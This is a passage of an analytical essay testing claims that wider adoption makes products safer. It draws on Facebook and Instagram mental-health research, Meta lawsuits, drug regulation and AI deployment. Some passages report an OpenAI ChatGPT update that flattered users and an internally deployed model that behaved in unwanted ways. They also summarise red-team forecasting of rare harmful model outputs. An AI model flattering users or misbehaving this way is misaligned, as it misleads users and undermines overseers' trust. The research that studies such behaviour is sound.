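Mark Zuckerberg published his open letter "Building Global Community" in February 2017, and Ingram (2017) reprinted it in *Here’s the Full Text of Mark Zuckerberg’s Manifesto*. Zuckerberg wrote that dangers such as terrorism, disease and natural disasters were increasingly global, while the infrastructure to protect people was not. He thought Facebook's users were "uniquely positioned to prevent disasters, help during crises, and rebuild afterwards".

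In some of his examples, wider use could plausibly improve safety. Safety Check lets people in a disaster tell their friends that they are safe. It works only if those friends are also on Facebook, so each new user makes it more useful to the others. With more users, more people might also see an alert about a missing child or notice that a friend seems suicidal.

But the letter's figures measure use, not harm prevented. Facebook had activated Safety Check almost 500 times in two years and sent more than a billion notifications. Users had raised $15 million after an earthquake in Nepal. Without Facebook, many of those people would have phoned their families or donated in another way, and the letter doesn't include an estimate of how many. Zuckerberg also mentioned bullying and live-streamed suicides, which he hoped artificial intelligence would help to find. The network could spread these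 harms, so they should be weighed against its benefits.

A year earlier, Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, had written a much blunter memo for employees called "The Ugly". 9to5Mac's *Newly-revealed 2016 internal memo says Facebook growth justified* reproduces the text, in which he wrote that connecting people might save someone on the brink of suicide or cost a life by exposing someone to bullies. Santa Clara University's *We Connect People* quotes his conclusion that anything that connects "more people more often is *de facto* good".

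Bosworth said growth was justified even if it caused harm, a position that no evidence about safety could count against. This was not an adoption claim, because he did not say that growth would reduce harm. The memo is also weak evidence of company policy. Bronner's *Read the Controversial 2016 Facebook Memo* reports that both Bosworth and Zuckerberg disavowed it when it leaked in 2018, and that Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate.

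Meta's more recent claims concern its own safeguards. In 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram, which limit who can contact teenagers and what they see, and let parents set time limits. After losing a case in New Mexico in March 2026, the company said it was "confident in our record of protecting teens online". Its lawyers said that it discloses the risks and works to remove harmful material, but that some gets through, as WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reports. These claims are separate from the claim that Facebook makes people safer as it grows, because a network can have good protections for teenagers whether it does good or harm on average.

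### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and expanded to other colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this staggered expansion in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), much as Ayres and Levitt had used LoJack's city-by-city arrival. They collected the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges and linked them to a national survey of student health with more than 430,000 responses.

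Facebook reached selective colleges first, and their students differed from others in many ways. The economists therefore used *difference-in-differences*, the method Li and colleagues applied to accidents at chemical plants. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained Facebook with the change at colleges whose access had stayed the same.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people are spread around the average). The economists estimated that this was about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The effect was larger among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, and the economists think these comparisons were the main mechanism.

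This study is the most direct test of the claim about connection, because it measures what happens when a whole community joins. The survey included students who never opened an account, so the result includes effects on non-users. But the Facebook of 2004 had no news feed or recommended videos, and students used it on computers, so the study doesn't show how today's Instagram affects a 14-year-old.

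### Paying people to leave

An experiment can remove self-selection. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow ran one before the US elections of November 2018 and reported it in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. About 61 percent would do it for less than $102. The economists randomly chose some of these people to be paid to deactivate and kept the rest as a control group.

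People who were paid to leave Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Their political views became less polarised, but they also knew less about the news. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group. The experiment left out the people who valued Facebook most, so it may overstate the average benefit of leaving.

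A larger pair of experiments followed in 2020, this time with Meta's cooperation, involving about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reported in 2025 that leaving Facebook for the six weeks before the presidential election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with leaving for only the first of those weeks. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations.

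Participants in all these experiments knew whether they had left the platform. Someone who has read that social media is bad for people may expect to feel better without it, and report feeling better for that reason. This objection applies less to the college study because few people in 2004 believed Facebook was bad for them.

### The evidence for small or mixed effects

Other researchers have found effects close to zero. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys covering a total of 355,358 adolescents. Researchers can find large or small effects in such surveys depending on which questions they pick, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis in all the ways they considered defensible. Technology use, which included television and games as well as social media, explained at most 0.4 percent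 of the variation in well-being.

In *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* (2023), Matti Vuorre and Przybylski compared Facebook's adoption figures with surveys of nearly a million people from 2008 to 2019. They found no evidence that wider adoption went with worse well-being. If anything, the relationship was slightly positive. Countries change in many other ways as their people go online, so this comparison cannot isolate Facebook's effect as well as the college study can. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

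These results disagree less than they seem to. Explaining 0.4 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004). A teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation above average would therefore be expected to have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations below average, which is roughly the size of the effects in the experiments. The two figures measure different things, but neither is evidence of a large effect on the average person.

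A small average effect can matter when billions of people use the product. Suppose 10 percent of a population score badly enough on a mental health scale to need help, and the whole population's scores then worsen by 0.085 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 11.6 percent would then need help, or 16,000 more people per million. As with lead and IQ, no doctor could identify which cases the product caused.

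The effects on individuals may also vary widely around the average. Some isolated teenagers find friends online, while others encounter material that encourages self-harm. The studies are fairly good evidence against the idea that connection generally makes people better off, at least for Facebook and mental health. They do not test whether Safety Check or missing-child alerts save lives, and those tools may well do so.

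### Why people use platforms they would rather not have

Zuckerberg could reply that billions of people choose to use his products, so they must benefit. Economists often reason this way. If someone pays $5 for a sandwich, it is probably worth at least $5 to her. The inference assumes that how well off she would be without the sandwich doesn't depend on what everyone else eats.

Social networks have *network effects*, meaning that their value to one person changes as others use them. The familiar kind makes the product better for users, but wider use can also make life worse for non-users. If the whole class organises its parties on Instagram, a student without an account misses them. She joins to avoid being left out, although she might have been happier if nobody had Instagram.

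Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth measured this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), with more than a thousand American college students and real money. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked about deactivating every account at the student's university, including the student's own.

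| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Active users who would be better off without the platform | 64% | 48% |

The second row suggests that both platforms make their users worse off, although the first row alone would suggest a large benefit. Compared with using TikTok like everyone else, an average user is $59 worse off if she alone leaves, but $28 better off if everyone leaves. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $87 worse than nobody having it. The same calculation gives $57 for Instagram. This harm to non-users comes from the platform's popularity, and it makes more people join.

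These figures cover only four weeks and come from students, who depend on one another more than most adults do. A student who wants TikTok gone for a month may not want it gone forever. But the experiment still shows that high use does not prove a benefit, even if users would demand a lot of money to give up their accounts.

Network effects also limit what the deactivation experiments can show. Participants left while their friends stayed, so they lost touch with those friends in a way they wouldn't have if everyone had left together. The experiments could therefore understate the benefit of leaving. The college study avoids this problem because whole campuses gained Facebook at once.

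### What Meta's own researchers found

Meta can run larger and better studies than outsiders because it controls the product and records what users do. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and to Congress. According to one slide, 32 percent of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse.

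The company replied that the newspaper had misrepresented the research. It said the survey had asked teenagers about twelve problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, and that for every problem except body image, more of the girls who struggled with it said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. This context was important, but teenagers can't easily tell how they would have felt without Instagram, so the survey can't establish that it caused the body image problems or that it helped with the other eleven.

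Meta had also run an experiment that could have helped to answer the causal question, according to school districts suing the company. Their court filing, made public in November 2025, describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reportedly felt less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. The districts allege that Meta ended the project and kept the results private, while some of its researchers defended the findings. One employee reportedly compared withholding the results to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

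Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that participants' answers reflected what they had heard about Facebook in the media. That objection is reasonable, as it is for the outside experiments, but it justifies publishing the study with a warning rather than withholding it. The result would have surprised few economists, since Allcott and colleagues had published a similar finding the same year. The allegation matters more for what it suggests about Meta's other research. If a company can choose which studies to publish, as Ethyl could with the Bureau of Mines' work, the favourable ones deserve less weight.

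Meta has sometimes given up control over which findings are published. In the 2020 election experiments, outside academics had the final say over the papers' content and published results that were unfavourable to the company. But Meta still decided whether to allow the project, and its employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called this "independence by permission".

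More documents came out during New Mexico's lawsuit. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes an August 2022 Meta presentation reporting that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with "problematic use". For 7.4 percent, that included use late at night, when it was probably replacing sleep. A 2020 presentation included a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. These documents show that Meta was measuring the problem and knew one way to reduce use. They do not prove that Instagram caused the lost sleep, because teenagers who can't sleep may also pick up their phones.

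The documents about sexual exploitation are more damaging to the claim that connection makes people safer. An internal study from June 2019 reported that 26 percent of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In an October 2020 chat, an employee blamed the feature that suggests new contacts for 80 percent of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, testified that a product good at connecting people by interest will also connect a man with little girls if they are his interest. The feature that connects people causes this harm, so improving it for ordinary users could also make it more dangerous when used by adults who seek to exploit children.

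### Testing the safety tools from outside

Outsiders can test some protections without Meta's data by creating accounts and using the features. Béjar worked with researchers at New York University and Northeastern University and with child safety groups to test 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers this way in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). They rated 30 as ineffective or no longer available and 9 as useful but limited. The other 8 worked as Meta had described, without limitations.

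Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, and that teenagers in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. The report's findings and these improvements could both be real, since a few effective features may account for most of the improvements. The testers chose the ratings, and Béjar is a prominent critic who later testified against the company, so it would be valuable for other researchers to repeat the tests. Test accounts can only show whether a feature works when someone tries it. To find out whether fewer teenagers come to harm, researchers need data on real users.

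The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to share data with researchers who study serious risks, including risks to children. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request data that the platforms do not publish. The law also covers public data, such as posts and reactions. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this public data too hard for researchers to obtain. The finding is not a ruling, and Meta denied breaking the law. Two months later the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

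### What the courts have decided

Thousands of American lawsuits accuse social media companies of knowingly designing their products to addict children. Most have never reached a verdict. By early November 2026, the main cases stood as follows:

| Case | Decision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman in Los Angeles against Meta and YouTube | Jury found both negligent and awarded $6 million | Meta has appealed |
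| New Mexico, on child safety | Jury imposed $375 million in penalties; judge ordered a further $567 million and new safeguards | Meta said it would appeal |
| New Mexico, on privacy and hate speech | Judge ordered a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled users | Meta said it would appeal |
| States' case in federal court in Oakland | None | Settled during trial |
| Two teenagers in Los Angeles | None | Settled with all four companies |

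In June, a judge refused to overturn the March verdict in Los Angeles, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and Meta appealed in July. The second Los Angeles trial, which lawyers had chosen as a test for similar cases, ended during jury selection when Snap, the owner of Snapchat, became the last company to settle. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

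New Mexico's case went furthest. In the first of its two parts, the state argued that Meta's public assurances about teenage safety conflicted with internal research, much of which the company had kept secret. The jury agreed that this conduct was unfair, MLex reports. Jurors had to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. They settled on 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

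That number equals about 42 percent of the average number of New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 who used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024. A jury's count is not a scientific estimate, but it gives a second reason to reject the inference that people benefit from a product because they use it. If the seller has withheld what a user needed to know, her choice to use the product is weak evidence that it is good for her.

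In the second part, Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. He compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). On 6 August he ruled against the company. He found that its platforms are "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers (Tech Policy Press, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

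There is strong evidence of a mental health crisis among young people in New Mexico. Their episodes of major depression more than doubled in about a decade, and the suicide rate among adolescents was 31 percent higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013. The evidence for how much Meta contributed is weaker. Depression rose during the years when teenagers got smartphones, but many other things changed too, and the court acknowledged the role of poverty, violence and family life. The court relied partly on expert testimony and on warnings from the US Surgeon General. Under nuisance law, Meta can be responsible even if other causes made teenagers more vulnerable, so the judge did not have to calculate Meta's share. An estimate of how many cases wider use caused would require that calculation.

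Biedscheid limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, ordered Meta to hide "like" counts from them by default and barred it from recommending children's accounts to adults. But he left infinite scroll, autoplay and recommended content unrestricted because competitors use them too, and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. Chemical companies faced a similar problem after Bhopal, but a social network that loses users to its rivals also becomes less useful to those who stay.

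### The settlement with the states

The states' case in Oakland would have tested more of the internal evidence. Bansal (2026) reports in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* that the states alleged Meta had designed its apps to keep children hooked despite what it knew from its own researchers. But on 26 August, after about a week of trial and before Zuckerberg testified, Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $17 billion without admitting wrongdoing, leaving the states' allegations unproven. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that a child safety advocate said she would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear what Meta knew and when.

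The proposed terms, which needed a judge's approval, go well beyond what Meta had done voluntarily. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. The terms would also require Meta to stop sending these users notifications at night and during school hours, and to respond within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content. The response target is measurable, unlike the vague standards of Responsible Care, but a fast response may not be a useful one.

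The agreement also includes terms meant to address competition. If rivals accept similar limits, Meta's daily limit drops to one hour and the night block expands to nine hours. About $5 billion of the payment depends on rivals both accepting similar limits and paying comparable amounts.

An independent auditor will have far more access to Meta than outside researchers have had, including its raw data, internal documents and staff, and can report concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) note in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that most of the auditor's recommendations are not binding, but that Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told them that the states apparently must keep the audit reports confidential. If so, regulators will be able to find out whether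 the tools work, but parents will have to rely on someone else's summary.

### Age limits

American law restricts the collection of data from children under 13, which has long discouraged companies from accepting them, but many children lie about their age. The settlement requires Meta, within a year, to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with set levels of accuracy. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that Meta will have to collect more data about all its users to do this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the deal as bad for both teenagers and adults (Greene, 2026, *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*).

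Australia went further on 10 December 2025, when it became the first country to require major platforms to keep out anyone under 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right about collective traps, a rule for everyone may help children more than advice to individual parents, because a child who leaves with her classmates misses less. But the number of accounts removed or restricted measures enforcement, not well-being, and some children will have opened new accounts or moved to other services.

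Researchers could compare Australians just under 16 with those just over 16, since the two groups are alike in most ways except that only the older one is allowed to have accounts. This comparison would miss part of the ban's effect, because the ban also changes the network for 16-year-olds whose younger friends have had to leave. Comparing Australian teenagers with those in similar countries, before and after the ban, would include these effects on friends, but also the effects of anything else that changed in Australia at the time.

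## Eight tests for a claim that adoption improves safety

Supporters of vaccines, car trackers, leaded gasoline, cigarettes, self-driving cars, chemicals, nuclear power and social media have argued that wider use, or the industry's own rules, would reduce harm. In each case somebody had to judge the claim, often from evidence that could not settle it. Each of the eight tests below is based on a way in which such evidence proved good or bad. Tests 1 to 5 concern whether the reduction in harm is real, and tests 6 to 8 concern whether anyone would find out and act if it were not.

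### 1. The company stated an outcome and a failure level in advance

Robert Kehoe promised in 1925 that Ethyl would stop selling leaded gasoline if anyone showed an actual hazard. He did not say how many poisonings, or how much lead in the blood, would count as a hazard, so no later finding could clearly oblige the company to stop. Responsible Care's pollution code had the same weakness, because it required "ongoing reduction" without saying how much. A claim passes this test if the people making it said beforehand which harm they would measure and what result would prove them wrong.

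*Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes an example from drug regulation. People with type 2 diabetes already have a high risk of heart disease, so in December 2008 the FDA set a limit on cardiovascular risk for new diabetes drugs. Companies had to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in patients taking the drug and patients on a control treatment. The FDA would consider approval only if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If it fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the company also had to run another trial after approval.

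*Updates on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* (Schnell, Rydén and colleagues, 2017) reports that trials had by then confirmed that all the drugs tested were safe by this standard, and that a few reduced the risk. Saxagliptin passed easily, with a ratio of 1.00 and an upper bound of 1.12. But patients taking it had 27 percent more hospital admissions for heart failure, which the main outcome did not include. Stating an outcome in advance stops a company from picking the most flattering result later, but investigators still have to look for harms that nobody listed.

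### 2. The count includes new users and non-users

LoJack in Mexico would have looked like a complete success if Gonzalez-Navarro had studied only the protected cars and missed the extra thefts in other states. The makers of low-tar cigarettes advertised less tar per cigarette, a measure that left out the smokers who would otherwise have quit.

A claim passes if it covers everyone the product could help or hurt. CDC's pneumococcal study did this by tracking infections in whole populations, including the additional cases from strains the vaccine did not cover. A rate per mile, per user or per ton of output fails on its own, but it can be useful if the company also publishes the amount of use so others can calculate the total.

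### 3. The comparison is with the best alternative

Sellers tend to compare a product with having nothing, or with the worst thing it might replace. Ethyl's supporters compared leaded gasoline with fuel that knocked, although Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend that did not. Tesla compares Autopilot on highways with average driving on all roads. A claim passes this test only if it compares the product with the best option people could realistically have had.

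That option may be the same product with fewer users, as when Yandell Henderson and Haven Emerson proposed supplying leaded fuel only to some garages. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI built a model to work alone for long periods and let staff use it under monitoring. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence that real use reveals faults, but because limited internal use was enough to reveal these ones, it is at least as good an argument for starting with few users.

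### 4. The evidence could have detected rare or slow harm

The 1926 study of leaded gasoline attributed no poisonings to the fuel, but by the rule of three it could not exclude a poisoning rate of about 2 percent. A claim passes this test if the investigators state the lowest rate of harm they could have detected, and the period and people they studied.

FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), an international guideline for long-term drugs, is unusually explicit about such limits. It calls for companies to treat about 1,500 people, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for at least a year. By its reasoning, if none of those 100 has a serious reaction, companies can conclude only that the true rate over a year is probably no higher than 3 percent. The guideline also states that the trials will probably not measure reactions that affect fewer than 1 patient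 in 1,000.

Adding users does not make slow harm appear sooner. Researchers have to follow users long enough for it to appear, and compare them with similar people who don't use the product. They can sometimes save time by measuring an early sign of harm. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guideline, calls such a measure a surrogate endpoint, and requires scientific evidence that it predicts how patients feel, function or survive. Machine-measured tar was a surrogate endpoint that lacked this evidence.

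### 5. More users teach something that fewer would not

Suppose a fault causes harm at random once in every 10,000 uses. By the rule of three in reverse, it has a 95 percent chance of appearing within about 30,000 uses, which cause about three harmful events. Now suppose that people use the product 100 million times a day and that the company needs four days to correct the fault:

100,000,000 × 4 ÷ 10,000 = 40,000 harmful events

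A smaller release finds the same fault a little later:

| | Small release | Wide release |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Time until the fault has a 95% chance of appearing | 3 days | 26 seconds |
| Time to correct it | 4 days | 4 days |
| Harmful events by then | 7 | 40,000 |

The wide release saves three days and causes almost 40,000 more harmful events.

Four days is a realistic delay. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a ChatGPT update that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. The company made a quick partial fix on the night of 27 April and began a full withdrawal the next day, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). A small trial had missed the problem because OpenAI had no specific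 test for flattery before release and the people in the trial seemed to like the new version. A trial with ten times as many people and the same measurements would probably have been just as misleading.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every harmful event and traces it to the product. If that happens for only one event in 100, a 95 percent chance of discovery takes 3 million uses and about 300 harmful events. A wider release would reach 3 million uses sooner, but better reporting would reduce the number of uses needed.

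More users do help find rarer faults. If a fault occurs once in 100 million uses, a release with 10,000 uses a day would need 82 years to have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. A release with 100 million uses a day would need three days. Even if correcting the fault took four more days, it would cause only about seven harmful events.

A developer can get much of this benefit through *staged release*, giving a system to a small group first and widening access only as the evidence supports it. If n uses have revealed no fault, any remaining fault probably causes harm in no more than 3/n of uses. A next stage of 10n uses should produce at most about 30 harmful events from that fault. Going directly from 30,000 uses to 400 million could produce 40,000 such events.

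In medicine, wider use reveals problems that trials miss. Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (abstract reprinted in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). For 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent, the agency later issued a boxed warning or safety communication, or the drug left the market over safety concerns. The first of these events came a median of 4.2 years after approval. *Accelerated approval* lets some drugs for serious diseases reach patients on earlier evidence. Among 52 new cancer drugs that received it from 2011 to 2020, 69 percent had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years (*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*). The 69 percent figure is higher partly because it includes ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count.

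Developers can also find rare faults in AI without releasing it widely. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has some probability of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how the highest of these probabilities grows as testers try more questions. They found that if Q(n) is the highest probability among n questions, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a roughly constant proportion with each tenfold increase in n.

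Suppose the worst of 100 questions produces a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Then −ln Q(n) has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another tenfold increase, to 10,000 questions, should reduce it to 6.1, or one harmful answer in about 460 tries. With 100,000 questions it should be 4.1, or one in about 60. Before anyone outside had found a fairly reliable way to misuse the model, the developer would learn that one probably exists.

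Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. But about a third of their forecasts for the worst question were too low, and the method assumes that the public will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Developers can also search for examples of one behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing so. None of the earlier training methods it tested did better than a simple baseline that first samples the model until it has collected real examples, which can take a great many samples when the behaviour is very rare.

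Another reason to widen a release is to find faults that affect only unusual users. *Guidance for Industry* notes that after approval, a drug may quickly reach a much larger population, in settings unlike those of the trials. A trial with 30,000 programmers won't reveal a fault that affects only children. But the remedy is usually a more varied group of users rather than a larger one, and a few hundred children might be enough.

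Some effects appear only when many people use a product. Scattered volunteers cannot produce herd immunity, and studying a student who joins a social network alone can't show what happens when all her classmates join. Even these effects may appear once a whole community adopts the product, before the whole country does. Economists got some of the best evidence on Facebook and LoJack because Facebook spread college by college and LoJack spread city by city.

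### 6. Outsiders can see the data and publish

A claim passes this test if people independent of the company can choose what to examine and publish what they find. Ethyl could withhold the Bureau of Mines' findings, and Meta allegedly withheld Project Mercury's, so favourable results from either company deserved less weight. Waymo's claim about crashes passes because the company publishes its mileage and the insurers' institute could do its own count.

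Some data should stay private, such as medical records or details that would help an attacker. For such data, a *third-party audit*, a check by an organisation independent of the company, can replace full publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out significant deception. In January 2026 the best existing practice reached only the lowest level, and the top two were not yet feasible. An audit also has to produce a conclusion that others can read, unlike INPO's confidential grades.

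### 7. Someone can stop the product, and has done so when needed

A claim passes this test only if someone has the power to stop the product and has used that power. California met both conditions when it suspended Cruise's permits. By contrast, the Peach Bottom nuclear plant kept running for 15 months after the industry group INPO gave it the lowest grade, until the federal regulator shut it down. The chemical association expelled nobody in Responsible Care's first decade.

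A record without any stops is hard to interpret, because there may have been nothing that needed stopping. Smaller interventions can then provide some evidence, especially if they show how fast the company reacts and whether its repairs work. Waymo's recall over school buses counts in the company's favour, although the first software update had failed.

Stopping use of the product must also end the harm. Ending the use of leaded gasoline did not remove the lead that had already settled on soil. If a company can't take its product back, most of the evidence has to be gathered before release.

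### 8. The company bears the cost of the harm

Responsible Care probably reduced accidents, which are expensive for chemical companies, but not pollution, which mostly harms other people. A claim passes this test if the company would pay for most of the harm, and soon enough to affect its decisions. Legal liability can have this effect, and so can an insurer that inspects its customers and charges careless ones more. The incentive is weak if the harm is slow, hard to trace, or could exceed what the company can pay. A company with $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage pays for at most a tenth of it.

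This test is the least direct because it predicts how a company will behave rather than measuring harm. It matters most for self-governance claims, where outsiders have to trust decisions they cannot observe.

### From the tests to a verdict

A claim can pass seven of the tests and still be false because it fails the eighth, so the tests do not add up to a score.

A claim is *supported* if evidence that could have proved it wrong instead shows less total harm than under the best alternative, and outsiders can check that evidence. It is *contradicted* if evidence good enough to detect a worthwhile reduction finds none, or finds an increase. Otherwise it is *not shown*. A failure is decisive if it breaks the mechanism by which the product or the rules should reduce harm:

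| Mechanism | Decisive failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Use reveals faults | A smaller release would reveal them too (test 5); the harm is too slow to notice (4); nobody can stop the product (7) | Leaded gasoline in 1926: not shown |
| The product replaces something worse | The count omits extra users or non-users (2); the comparison is with the wrong alternative (3) | Waymo and injuries: supported. Tesla's Autopilot: not shown. Low-tar cigarettes: contradicted |
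| Users protect non-users | Nobody measured the effect on non-users (2) | Pneumococcal vaccine: supported |
| Companies police one another | The harm costs the company little (8) and nobody can stop it (7) | Responsible Care and pollution: contradicted |

The other failures usually only reduce confidence in a claim. For example, LoJack's makers never stated an outcome in advance, but independent economists chose one and measured it. Secrecy has a larger effect, because if only the company has the data, the best verdict a claim can get is "not shown", even if it is true.

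Each verdict applies to a particular claim, place and time. The verdict on Waymo covers injuries in the cities where it operates, not deaths or driving in snow. Verdicts can also change, and low-tar cigarettes looked better in the 1970s than in 2001.

A result of "not shown" leaves open whether the product is safe or dangerous. What should happen next depends on who has to supply the evidence. Under American drug law, a company cannot sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Under Kehoe's rule, sales continue until somebody proves harm. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the company's 2025 safety statement leaned towards Kehoe's position because it favoured release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

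A company can exploit such a rule by demanding ever more proof. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The opposite mistake is to ban everything not yet proved safe, which would also prevent people from gathering the evidence. If a claim has not been shown to be true and the possible harm is limited, a small, closely watched release is often the best choice.

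### Safety cases and drug approval

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system will stay within acceptable limits, with evidence for each step. Aviation and nuclear engineering use safety cases, and several leading AI developers now refer to them in their safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that few AI developers have adopted them so far and that experts disagree about whether they suit general-purpose AI.

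A safety case is meant to show that a product is acceptably safe, which does not establish that wider use would improve safety. A new car might be acceptably safe and still increase total injuries if people drive it on trips they would otherwise have made by train. The tests can also help a reviewer find gaps in a safety case. Ethyl could have based a persuasive safety case on the 1926 study, but a reviewer who applied test 4 would have objected that the study could not detect harm that develops slowly.

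A safety case also depends on how "acceptable" is defined, and Bengio and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks lacked clear methods for defining it. They also cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

Drug approval comes closer to meeting the eight tests. The FDA requires evidence from well-controlled studies and expects companies to choose the main analysis in advance. It also sees evidence that the public does not, and drugs do leave the market when serious problems emerge. Drug approval does less well on tests 2 and 3, because a trial measures outcomes only for its own patients, and a company can often compare its drug with a placebo instead of the best existing treatment.

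The standard for drugs also changes. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced that one clinical trial would normally be enough for approval, and former officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The agency's draft guideline of June 2026 requires one sound trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as a successful trial of the same drug in a closely related disease.

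### An interested party can be right

Companies know their products best, and some of their claims are true. The insurers' institute, for example, broadly confirmed Waymo's figure for injury crashes.

Hiscott notes that industry-funded research is more likely to reach conclusions that favour the industry. This is a reason to check such research, not to discard it. Under the rules for diabetes drugs, for example, the company had to show that its drug was safe enough, but an independent committee decided which events counted as heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths (*Report from the 1st Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*).

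### Delay also costs lives

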